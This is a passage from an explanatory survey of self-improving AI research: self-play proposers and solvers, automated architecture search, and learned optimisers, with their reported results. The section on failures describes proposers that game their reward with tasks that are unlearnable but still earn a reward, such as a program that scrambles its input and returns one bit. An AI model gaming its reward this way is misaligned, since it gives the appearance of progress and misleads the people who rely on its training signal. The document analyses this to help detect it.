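1. The model reads a random sample from 155 existing puzzles and writes similar ones. A filter removes duplicates, broken code and trivial puzzles. If the 5271 above were 35, for instance, the answer would be 5, and the filter rejects integer puzzles with an answer from −10 to 100.
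2. The model attempts each remaining puzzle 128 times.
3. Python runs every attempt, with a one-second limit, and the system keeps up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, preferring the shortest.
4. The model trains on the puzzles and their solutions.

The largest model the researchers trained had 2.7 billion parameters. It solved 7.5% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts before training on a million of its own verified pairs, and 20.6% afterward.

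A further comparison separated the effect of the interpreter's check from the effect of having more data. Codex, a stronger model, produced one million pairs with unchecked solutions and another million with checked solutions. The same small model scored 21.5% after training on the unchecked pairs and 38.2% after training on the checked ones. The 21.5% was only slightly higher than its score after training on its own checked pairs.

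The researchers stopped after two rounds because the second added only a modest gain for the resources it used. They always prompted for more puzzles like the originals, so nothing in the process made the puzzles harder as the model improved.

### Training a proposer with a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, added that pressure by rewarding the model for its problems as well as its solutions. One language model plays both roles, the proposer and the solver. Each task hides one part of a program, its input or its output. With the program x × x + 1, the solver might have to:

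- predict the output for the input 3
- find an input that gives 10, where both 3 and −3 are correct
- write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs, plus a short description

The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different results when run twice. The solver then attempts the task several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

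- 0, if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s*, otherwise

A task earns 0 if the solver never or always gets it right, and 0.5 if the solver gets it right half the time.

Many questions have answers that an interpreter can't check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without one by training two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Before any deduction for repetition, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one.

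The table compares these two rewards with learnability. In the R-Zero column, the success rate means agreement with the most common answer.

| Success rate | Learnability | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty get the highest reward, but their formula favours tasks that the solver rarely gets right. Limiting the number of attempts weakens this effect, because the solver will often fail every attempt at a very hard task, which then gets no reward. With eight attempts and a true success rate of *p*, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) finds that a similar reward is highest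 at a success rate of around 0.2.

The 0% row never applies to R-Zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. A question that the Solver always gets wrong can still earn the full reward if five of the ten answers share the same mistake.

Both methods raised scores. Absolute Zero raised coding models' average scores across coding and maths benchmarks, and larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model finished 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems curated by people. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the base models had already learned from human text and code. A Llama model, however, gained less from Absolute Zero (3.2 points) than from a method that used human-curated data (4.5 points).

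R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. It also provides some evidence on whether a better proposer leads to more improvement, which would make the loop recursive. The same starting Solver reached only 45.0 when trained on questions from an untrained Challenger, so training the Challenger accounts for about four of the 6.5 points gained. For an 8-billion-parameter model the difference was smaller, 53.7 with a trained Challenger and 52.1 with an untrained one. This resembles a swap test, but the two conditions use different amounts of computation because training the Challenger takes extra.

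The systems also make different choices about how to judge difficulty, check results and keep the tasks varied.

| System | Difficulty | Check | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Score between 50 and 300 | Simulator | Priority for novel courses |
| PAIRED | Gap between two agents | Simulator | No separate rule: the adversary has to keep finding new gaps |
| OMNI-EPIC | Archive of successes and failures | Model-written success function | Language model judges novelty |
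| Haluptzok and colleagues | Filter for trivial puzzles | Python | Random sample of human puzzles in each prompt |
| Absolute Zero | Reward based on success rate | Python | Prompt shows past tasks and asks for a different one |
| R-Zero | Reward based on agreement, then a filter that keeps 3 to 7 matching answers out of 10 | Majority vote | Penalty for similar questions |

The last two columns matter as much as the first. R-Zero penalises each question by the share of the batch made up of near-duplicates, so if 20 questions out of 100 are nearly the same, each loses 0.2. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

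### Failures and their signs

The simplest failure is a stream of trivial or impossible tasks, which keeps the success rate near 100% or 0%. But a rate near 50% doesn't prove that the tasks are useful. Suppose a proposer writes a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and returns a single bit. The task is valid and Python can check the answer, but the solver can only guess. The solver succeeds half the time and learns nothing, yet the proposer still receives a reward of 0.5 under Absolute Zero's formula.

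*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents* argues more generally that a sufficiently intelligent proposer can earn high rewards with strategies that teach the solver nothing useful, whereas the rules of chess and Go force a strong opponent to set useful problems. The paper includes Absolute Zero among the affected methods, and suggests grounding the tasks in real material and limiting the amount of self-play. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related criticism of R-Zero's reward, which measures how confused the solver is but not whether the problem would improve the solver's use of tools. An assessor should therefore look for gains on separate tests, since the proposer's reward can stay high even if the solver doesn't improve.

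Loss of variety is harder to spot because each task can look fine on its own. Signs include a growing share of near-duplicate tasks and falling entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, and fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout. A solver's entropy is likely to fall somewhat as it becomes more certain of correct answers, so a drop in the proposer's entropy is more worrying.

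Several later methods are designed to keep the questions varied. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several solvers and gives the proposer extra reward when they disagree. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts a few human examples in the proposer's prompt and trains the solver on a mix of human and synthetic tasks.

The third failure, reinforcing wrong answers, is the main risk when a system replaces an outside check with a vote. Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero's majority answers against those of GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The majority answers were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The vote became less reliable because the questions were getting harder, and the Solver was also depending on it more. Performance eventually fell too. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, while the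 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three and then dropped from 49.1 to 46.5. Larger models improved for more rounds, but none in that comparison was close to the size of a frontier model.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) shows how much an executable check can help. It generates simulated worlds for questions about video, so a program can work out the right answer. On 7,420 groups of eight answers, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong label 52.5% of the time. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight gave the same wrong answer, so even requiring unanimity would not have caught the error. Detecting this failure requires checking a sample of answers independently, because agreement can rise whether the model is becoming more accurate or more consistently wrong. With labels from the program, the larger model's solver improved from 25.9% to 42.8% on held-out questions.

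### What a closed system needs

These failures correspond closely to the conditions that Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out for a system that gets no new information from outside:

- **Feedback** has to be informative, and has to stay in line with what an outside observer wants.
- **Coverage** has to remain broad enough that the system keeps generating experience wherever the observer cares about performance.
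- **Scale** means enough computing power, memory and learning capacity.

Without feedback, the system changes but doesn't necessarily improve. Good feedback is not enough, because a system can rank two answers correctly and still never produce the better one. Schaul treats scale as a practical limit that growing computing power may remove, but feedback and coverage as limits in principle. A learner can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but not to correct the feedback itself.

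Schaul's example is a hypothetical closed system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It contains an agent that writes mathematics, a program that checks proofs and a collection of statements to prove. The agent earns a reward for each new proof and can add its own lemmas, which may help with later proofs. Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because a proof checker provides reliable feedback, which most uses of language lack.

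For those, Schaul proposes having the system play many narrow "language games", each with rules and a score that code can express. A reliable score is easier to write for one game than for language in general. A separate critic then only has to decide which games are worth playing, and can do so after seeing their effects.

The conditions are hard to disagree with, partly because words like "sufficiently" and "enough" don't specify in advance how much coverage is needed. The more substantial disagreement is with Jiang and colleagues, who think learning has to keep reaching beyond any fixed source of data. Their example is a virtual assistant that books taxis and buys products, which would soon be out of date without news of events and new products. A closed system can work out the consequences of rules it already has, and code lets it invent new rules and simulated worlds, but it can't discover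 current prices that way.

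## Systems that redesign their architecture

If a network's structure is wrong for the job, as when the heater's single multiplication couldn't fit x × x + 1, better tasks can't help. The network needs a different architecture, which is a level-three change. Researchers automated such changes long before language models could program, by using a search to choose from a list of options.

### Choosing from a menu

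In neural architecture search, people first choose a set of building blocks, such as convolutions, which detect small patterns across an image. A search method then picks blocks from this set and connects them into candidate architectures. A proxy, which is a test that takes much less compute than full training, estimates how good each candidate would be.

The proxy saves computing time. With five possible blocks at each of four positions, there are 625 networks. Training each one for a day would take 625 days on one machine, while training each for an hour would take 26 days. The proxy works only if the networks that perform best after an hour would also perform best after a day.

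*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), from Google Brain, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generates a string that describes a network. The system builds that network, trains it and measures its accuracy, then adjusts the controller to make high-scoring designs more likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the search found an image network better than most that people had designed. On a language task, it found a recurrent cell (the unit that carries information from one word to the next) that outperformed earlier ones.

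These searches mostly recombined known parts because they could use only what was on the menu. A search can connect convolutions in a new way, but it can't produce attention, the operation that lets each word in a text draw on the others, unless the menu includes the pieces to build it. Designers filled menus with blocks they already trusted. They also kept menus short, as they had kept synthesis languages small, because each added block enlarges the search. A sixth block in the example above would raise the number of networks from 625 to 1,296.

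The controller gets better at proposing networks as it searches, but people wrote the rule that trains it, and none of the networks it designs becomes the next controller.

### A model that edits its own configuration

Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, connected the two ends. In their system, the model that proposes the edits is also the model that the edits change. It is a small transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models, and it starts with two layers for reading the input, two for writing the output, eight attention heads and an internal layer 1,024 units wide. Each round has four steps:

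1. The model trains on pairs of short programs. Each pair contains the code for a transformer and a copy with one number changed.
2. The model receives its own code and writes eight modified versions.
3. The system discards versions that crash and trains each of the others for one pass over 1,024 examples.
4. The version with the lowest average loss becomes the model's new code, unless the original did better.

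A new model with the winning structure then trains, and the cycle repeats. In the example the paper gives, only the width changes, from 1,024 to 1,331.

A reader could object that these edits are trivial. The training pairs contain only four kinds: adding or removing a reading layer, a writing layer or an attention head, and changing the width by up to 50%. A few lines of code could make the same edits at random, without a language model.

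A deeper problem with the training is that the edits in the pairs are random, so a model that learned the pairs perfectly would propose random edits. Getting better at the training task therefore doesn't make the model better at choosing useful changes. Sheng and Padmanabhan acknowledge that the edits are "more or less random" and credit the selection step for the gains, but people wrote that step and it never changes. The system rewrites its own architecture and the changes persist, but they don't make the next improvement easier to find.

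The same method achieved somewhat more when the model designed image networks, because it could add convolutional layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 20% to 70%, still well below that of the best networks of the time. The starting network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, so most of the gain probably came from adding convolutions, which were already known to suit images.

### Editing the whole training script

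A language model that writes reliable Python can do without a menu. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, which gives a coding agent a working training script and lets it change almost anything. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes the loop:

1. A person writes a page of instructions on what to explore.
2. The agent edits one file, `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop.
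3. The script trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.
4. An evaluation measures bits per byte on held-out text, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte. Lower is better.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it reverts the file and tries something else.

This allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that in Karpathy's two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) puts the larger model's time to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 1.80 hours, down from 2.02. According to a guide from the software company Apidog, a further round of changes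 cut this to 1.65 hours.

Critics compared autoresearch with AutoML, the older field that includes neural architecture search. In principle, autoresearch differs in its search space, because `train.py` can hold any program, but the agent may use only part of that space. Among the first 20 changes, one added a missing multiplier to the attention calculation and another added regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, to one group of weights. The multiplier is a tiny change to the architecture, while the regularisation belongs to the optimiser or the loss function, depending on how the programmer writes it. In the later round, the agent improved two structural mechanisms, one that mixes in information from the previous word and one that subtracts part of a middle layer's output. Three of these four changes are structural, but none is a new kind of network, and four examples can't establish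 how the rest divide between structure and tuning.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a proper count for a similar loop in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave teams of agents three training scripts to improve, with a specialist for each area, such as architecture, optimisation or data. Nobody intervened during the search.

| Task | Trials | Architecture trials | Kept | Start | End |
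|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: lowest bits per byte within limits on file size and time | 900 | 95 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12: highest benchmark score in a fixed time | 200 | 42 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: shortest training time with 96% accuracy | 97 | 20 | 4 | 26.36 s | 25.15 s |

Architecture accounted for 157 of the 1,197 trials (13.1%), counting both successful and failed edits. This is a lower bound on structural change, because specialists in other areas sometimes also rewrote the model's code. The agents combined and transferred known techniques, and Ning and colleagues say none of the proposals was as structurally novel as the original transformer.

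Agents found far fewer improvements when they could not see the record of earlier trials. In a control on Parameter Golf, they found 3 in 200 trials, compared with 16 for the full team.

### How far the agents stray from known designs

Other studies found a similar preference for known parts. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) broke methods designed by agents and by people into modules and compared them. The agents occasionally matched or beat the best human method, but most of their designs recombined choices already present in human work. *1GC-7RC* (2026) examined 245 runs by seven agents. On a task that involved training a small language model, four agents kept the default architecture and tuned it carefully, while the other three switched to more modern components. Those three had the lowest scores across the whole benchmark, although the paper attributes this to a strategic decision rather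 than a lack of machine-learning knowledge.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two language models ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, in a space of 108,000 possible configurations. They settled on a combination that no person had proposed, and after 50 experiments their search reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. This is more than tuning, but the winning design was again a recombination, joining an existing video model to an existing sequence encoder.

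Recombination can still produce large improvements. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of designs in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. They report 105 state-of-the-art designs. The best improved on DeltaNet, a human design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, also a human design, did.

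*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) returns to a menu of parts, but has language models write it. One agent explores the data, another proposes complete networks, and others split a promising network into stages with slots for alternative parts. A conventional search then tests combinations of these parts. This keeps the older method's efficient search without needing people to write the menu, although the models still have to come up with the parts.

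Keeping a change only if it improves the score, as autoresearch does, also discourages bold designs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent had sole charge of a vision network for ten weeks. The network had to compare its feature channels, without using attention between different places in the image. The agent followed the same rule as autoresearch and made about 100 changes, one at a time, using some 2,400 GPU-hours.

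This is greedy hill-climbing, which keeps a change only if it immediately improves the result. If a new layer hurts performance at first and helps only after a second change, the agent discards it before trying the second change. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's cautious choices mostly to this rule, and partly to its tendency to avoid bold ideas after some had failed and to favor familiar papers. One early change produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. Dozens of experiments then achieved little, until the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and let it make deeper code changes. Because they changed several things at once and this was a single run, it is hard to know which change helped.

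A model that programs poorly doesn't get as far as these problems. *DARWIN* (Jiang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to edit the training code of ten tiny language models over five generations. Of 48 training runs, 18 hit errors, and the system repaired only three. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, fell from 38.50 to 37.70 in the fourth generation, but the best model of the fifth scored 38.57. Jiang found no significant improvement, though the abstract presents the results more favourably and counts a fall in hardware utilisation from 0.397 to 0.392 as a gain. Writing code that ran was clearly a bottleneck for GPT-4o-mini, but that explains little about why stronger agents keep to familiar designs.

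### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from Meta's researchers, dated May 2026. In one, agents choose from a set of basic building blocks, and in the other they write code freely. The first, AIRA-Compose, uses 11 agents to arrange the blocks into complete models, with 24 hours for each search. The agents test candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers then scale the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. The search produced 14 architectures in two families. AIRAformers are variants of the transformer, while AIRAhybrids also contain Mamba layers, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward.

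The main baselines were Llama 3.2, a language model designed by Meta's staff, and the best designs from Composer, an earlier architecture search. At 1 billion parameters, the new architectures consistently outperformed both. AIRAformer-D was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2 on downstream tasks, and AIRAhybrid-D was 3.8% more accurate. Pepe and colleagues also compared how quickly the designs improve with scale. AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. AIRAhybrid-C scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid.

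AIRA-Design gives 20 agents more freedom by having them write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark that tests models on long inputs, their designs came within 2.3% of the best human result on document matching and within 2.6% on text classification. On the autoresearch task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte, better than the previous lowest published score.

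The agents that chose from a menu of building blocks beat strong human designs, while those inventing attention mechanisms came close to the human record but did not pass it. The benchmarks are too different for a fair comparison of the two approaches, but the results fit the other evidence that agents are better at arranging parts than at inventing them. People also did much of the work in advance. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* notes that they defined the design space, the building blocks and the evaluation.

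Large models such as Opus 4.5 designed much smaller models, so better designs did not improve the models doing the designing. Pepe and colleagues still call the work "a clear step toward recursive self-improvement".

### When small models mislead

A laboratory can't train a frontier model for each of 700 ideas, so every system here relies on results from small models. AIRA-Compose offers the best evidence that this can work, since designs chosen at a few million parameters still won at a billion. But the researchers scaled up only the winners, so they would have missed any design that does badly at a few million parameters but very well at a billion.

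*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, explains much of why small tests mislead. The researchers trained language models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

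If a researcher tries four random combinations of settings for each new architecture, the chance that at least one comes close to the best is 1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴, or 28%, for the smaller model, and 73% for the larger one. A small-scale comparison of two architectures can therefore easily favor the one that happened to get better settings. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations per model size to predict accurately how loss falls with scale, and with four they saw no pattern. At 256 runs per design, autoresearch's 700 experiments would cover fewer than three designs. A simple comparison may need fewer runs, but these figures suggest that testing an edit reliably takes far more computing than writing it.

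The same result is a reason to expect gains from tuning to shrink as models grow. If large models are less sensitive to their settings, a setting that fixes a poorly performing small model may make little difference to a large one.

The effects of structural changes can also depend on scale. Lourie and colleagues found that normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, works better before each block than after it as models grow. Some of the small-scale findings from Safdar and Saadeldin's agent reversed on ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection. The agent's final design was usable there but fell short of the state of the art. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over, but only to a model twice as deep, which is still tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory.

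### What to choose and what to check

The designer of such a system has to decide how much the agent may change, how small to make the test models and how long to train each one.

| System | What can change | Small test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and Padmanabhan | Four numbers | One pass over 1,024 examples | Further training of each round's winner |
| autoresearch | Anything in one file | Five minutes of training | A model twice as deep |
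| AIRA-Compose | The arrangement of given blocks | Models with millions of parameters | 350 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | Model code, within one design constraint | Small image collections | ImageNet-1K |

Choosing from a menu ensures that nearly every candidate runs, but excludes anything the menu's designers didn't think of. Writing code freely removes that restriction, but many more candidates fail. In Ning and colleagues' three runs, 560 of the 1,197 trials produced no valid score because they crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. Smaller models and shorter runs allow more attempts, but their results are less reliable predictors of performance in full training.

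To find out whether a gain will vanish at scale, an assessor can compare the old and new designs at three or more sizes, tuning both with equal effort. A lead that narrows as size increases suggests the gain may vanish, even if the new design is still ahead at the largest size tested. The nanochat project, which Karpathy's agent was improving, requires changes to be principled enough to work across models of different depths, according to its documentation on Mintlify.

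Overfitting to the validation set is harder to detect from inside the loop, because the score keeps improving. If 700 edits had no real effect and their scores varied only by chance, the best of them would still look about three standard deviations better than average. Repeating the winning run with different random starting weights shows whether it won by chance. An agent can also adapt the design to quirks of the validation text. Detecting this requires text on which the agent has never received a score, because repeated runs on the same text won't reveal it.

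A fixed time limit distorts comparisons, because a faster script trains the model on more text in the time allowed. In the NanoChat-D12 run, one agent replaced slow attention code with a faster version. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data, and the benchmark score rose. This is a real improvement for anyone who wants to train that model on that hardware, but the network doesn't necessarily learn more from each sentence. Comparing the two versions after the same amount of training text separates the effect of speed from that of better learning. Testing them on another type of GPU also helps, because autoresearch tunes the model to the machine it runs on, as adlrocha points out. Longer runs are worthwhile too, since five minutes favours small networks that learn quickly over larger ones that would eventually overtake them.

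## Systems that redesign their optimiser

Short tests are even riskier for optimisers, because an optimiser acts at every step of training and its faults may take thousands of steps to show. At level four, producing a new rule has often been easier than finding out whether it is any better.

### Three update rules on one weight

Gradient descent, the heater's optimiser, has two weaknesses in a large network. Gradients differ greatly in size from one weight to another, so no single learning rate suits them all. Each gradient also comes from a small random batch of data, which makes it noisy. Most modern optimisers therefore keep a running record of past gradients and use it to rescale each step.

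In the rules below, *g* is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and *m* and *v* are running averages that start at zero.

**Gradient descent**
- *w* ← *w* − η*g*

**Adam**, the usual choice for the past decade
- *m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*
- *v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²
- *w* ← *w* − η × *m̂* / (√*v̂* + ε)

The hats mark a correction for *m* and *v* starting at zero. After *t* steps, *m̂* = *m*/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and *v̂* = *v*/(1 − 0.999ᵗ). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

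**Lion**, which came out of an automated search
- *w* ← *w* − η × sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
- *m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Lion and AdamW (the common version of Adam) also shrink every weight slightly at each step. This is called weight decay, and the example leaves it out.

On the heater's first step, *w* is 1, *g* is −8 and η is 0.1. Gradient descent moves the weight to 1.8. For Adam, *m* becomes −0.8 and *v* becomes 0.064, and the correction turns these into −8 and 64. Dividing −8 by √64 gives −1, so the weight moves to 1.1. Lion takes the sign of −0.8, which is also −1, so it moves the weight to 1.1 as well. If the gradient had been −0.08, gradient descent would have moved the weight by only 0.008, while Adam and Lion would still have moved it by 0.1.

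Adam and Lion differ when successive gradients disagree. Suppose a noisy batch gives +2 at the second step.

| Rule | Weight after *g* = −8 | Weight after *g* = +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adam | 1.1 | 1.147 |
| Lion | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Adam's average gradient still points in the earlier direction, so the weight moves about half a step further that way. Lion's average is still close to zero, so the new gradient determines the sign of the update and the weight moves back by a full 0.1. Because every Lion step is full size, the weight can settle only if a separate schedule lowers the learning rate.

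### VeLO: a neural network as the rule

One way to automate optimiser design is to replace the update formula with a small neural network that takes in gradients and returns weight changes. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest attempt at this of its time. For each block of weights, one network takes in summary statistics, the training loss and the share of the run completed, and sets the weights of a much smaller network. This second network has four units per layer and calculates the change to each individual weight. It has to be tiny because it runs for every weight at every step.

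This is meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts the learning process itself:

1. Draw a random task, with its own type of model, dataset, size and loss function.
2. Train the model to the end of its run with slightly varied copies of VeLO.
3. Shift VeLO's own weights towards the variations that gave a lower final loss.

This took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

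Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with 15 human-designed optimisers on 83 small tasks. They tuned the learning rates of the human-designed optimisers but did not tune VeLO, which still reached a lower training loss on every task. VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam on about half of the tasks, and it beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of Adam, on over 85% of them.

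VeLO also matched or beat standard optimisers on several kinds of task missing from its training, such as object detection, but it failed on others. It fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters, which is unsurprising since few of the models it practised on had even 25 million. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably with VeLO and did worse than with an untuned human-designed optimiser. Results also deteriorated as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest in VeLO's training, and in one case the final loss was worse than after a shorter run. When VeLO was used to train a simulated four-legged robot, one of two training methods produced a robot that only stood still.

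*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO independently and found less favourable results, even on ordinary tasks. VeLO needed tuning after all and was no faster than its competitors. The user also has to specify the total number of steps in advance, which makes extending a run awkward.

The problem with size may not be permanent. *Celo2* (2026) presents a learned optimiser that stays stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, beats a tuned AdamW there, and reaches VeLO's final loss in about half the time. The full version combines its learned rule with parts of human-designed optimisers, so these results are not due to the network alone.

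VeLO's practice tasks included training other learned optimisers, which brings it close to a recursive system. But people wrote the procedure that trained VeLO, and VeLO did not rewrite it.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion: a program as the rule

The other approach is program synthesis, with the score after training as the specification. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs and a list of 65 mathematical operations, none beyond high-school level. Each program had three functions, which set up its variables, made predictions and learned from the right answer. The search repeatedly picked the best of a random handful of programs, copied it, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

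Useful programs are rare in such a space. Even for linear regression, with programs limited to the necessary operations, only about one in ten million random programs beat a hand-designed solution. Evolution did better than random search because it could build on partial successes.

In one experiment, programs had to reproduce the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. When the search scored programs on a single network, the best program had that network's weights written into it. When the search used up to 100 networks, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and the best program contained backpropagation and gradient descent. Real and colleagues had restricted this search to operations that such networks use, so it did not start entirely from scratch. With a wider set of operations, the best program told pairs of image categories apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared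 with 82.2% for a simple human-designed network.

People still had to make the results usable. A program might set its learning rate to the product of two vectors because that product happened to have a good value on the search tasks. It wouldn't have a good value on other tasks, so the researchers had to find such lines and replace the product with a constant they could tune.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the search to the optimiser alone and started it from AdamW. Programs could be any length and combine 45 mathematical functions in any order. A random search of two million programs found nothing that performed nearly as well as AdamW, so starting from AdamW mattered. Each evolutionary search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The system detected that most were duplicates and trained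 models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The whole project used around 3,000 TPU-days, about a fortieth of VeLO's total, though the chips may not be comparable.

Each test took less than 20 minutes, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Many searches overfitted, so scores on the small tests kept rising while performance on larger ones fell. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best programs in stages. Only those that beat AdamW on a task ten times larger than the original tests went on to one a hundred times larger.

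The winner was not yet Lion. It contained an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference, a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote, and three lines that together amounted to taking a sign. It also kept two running averages where one was enough. After the researchers removed all this, the heater's version would be:

```python
def lion(w, gradient, m):
    step = sign(0.9 * m + 0.1 * gradient)
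    m = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * gradient
    return w - 0.1 * step, m
```

Lion stores one average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory. It raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points and cut the computation for training image generators by up to 2.3 times. Google deployed it to predict clicks on search advertisements. However, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity on language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search whose optimiser also uses sign-based updates and beat Adam on image benchmarks.

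*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) credits Lion's short, readable rule with making it easier to analyse, implement and compare. Readability also allowed people to clean up the rule by deleting a useless arcsine, which they could not have done in a trained network such as VeLO. When VeLO's runs diverged on a language model with 100 million parameters, Metz and colleagues had to add weight decay from outside the network, without fixing the cause, and this gave VeLO a setting to tune. VeLO is more flexible, however. It set its own step sizes, which differed between blocks of weights by up to a factor of a million, whereas people have to choose Lion's schedule.

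### Short-horizon bias

A search can choose badly if its test runs are too short, even if its range of candidates is perfect. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short runs favour learning rates that are far too small, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. This bias appeared even with runs of 100 steps, a typical length for such research.

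A network with two weights shows why. The first weight has a steep loss and a noisy gradient, and contributes 0.5 to the starting loss. The second has a loss a thousand times less curved and no noise, and contributes 2. Under gradient descent, the expected losses are:

| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.77 |

The small rate quickly stops the first weight from bouncing around, so it looks better after ten steps. But it hardly moves the second weight, which accounts for most of the loss. A search that stopped at ten steps would pick the wrong rate every time. VeLO's training avoided this problem by completing every practice run, which is one reason it took so much compute.

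### How the new rules compare once everyone is tuned

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the human-designed optimiser that any automated one now has to beat. It treats a whole matrix of weights together, whereas Adam and Lion treat each weight separately. The averaged gradient of a matrix can be broken down into directions of different strengths, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, an operation called orthogonalisation, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones. For a single weight, this is the same as taking the sign of the averaged gradient. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their search lacked the functions needed to build advanced matrix methods, so it had the same limitation as a search over a menu of architectures.

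Laboratories have adopted Muon to train large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among these models, and repeats the claim that Muon needs about half as many steps as AdamW.

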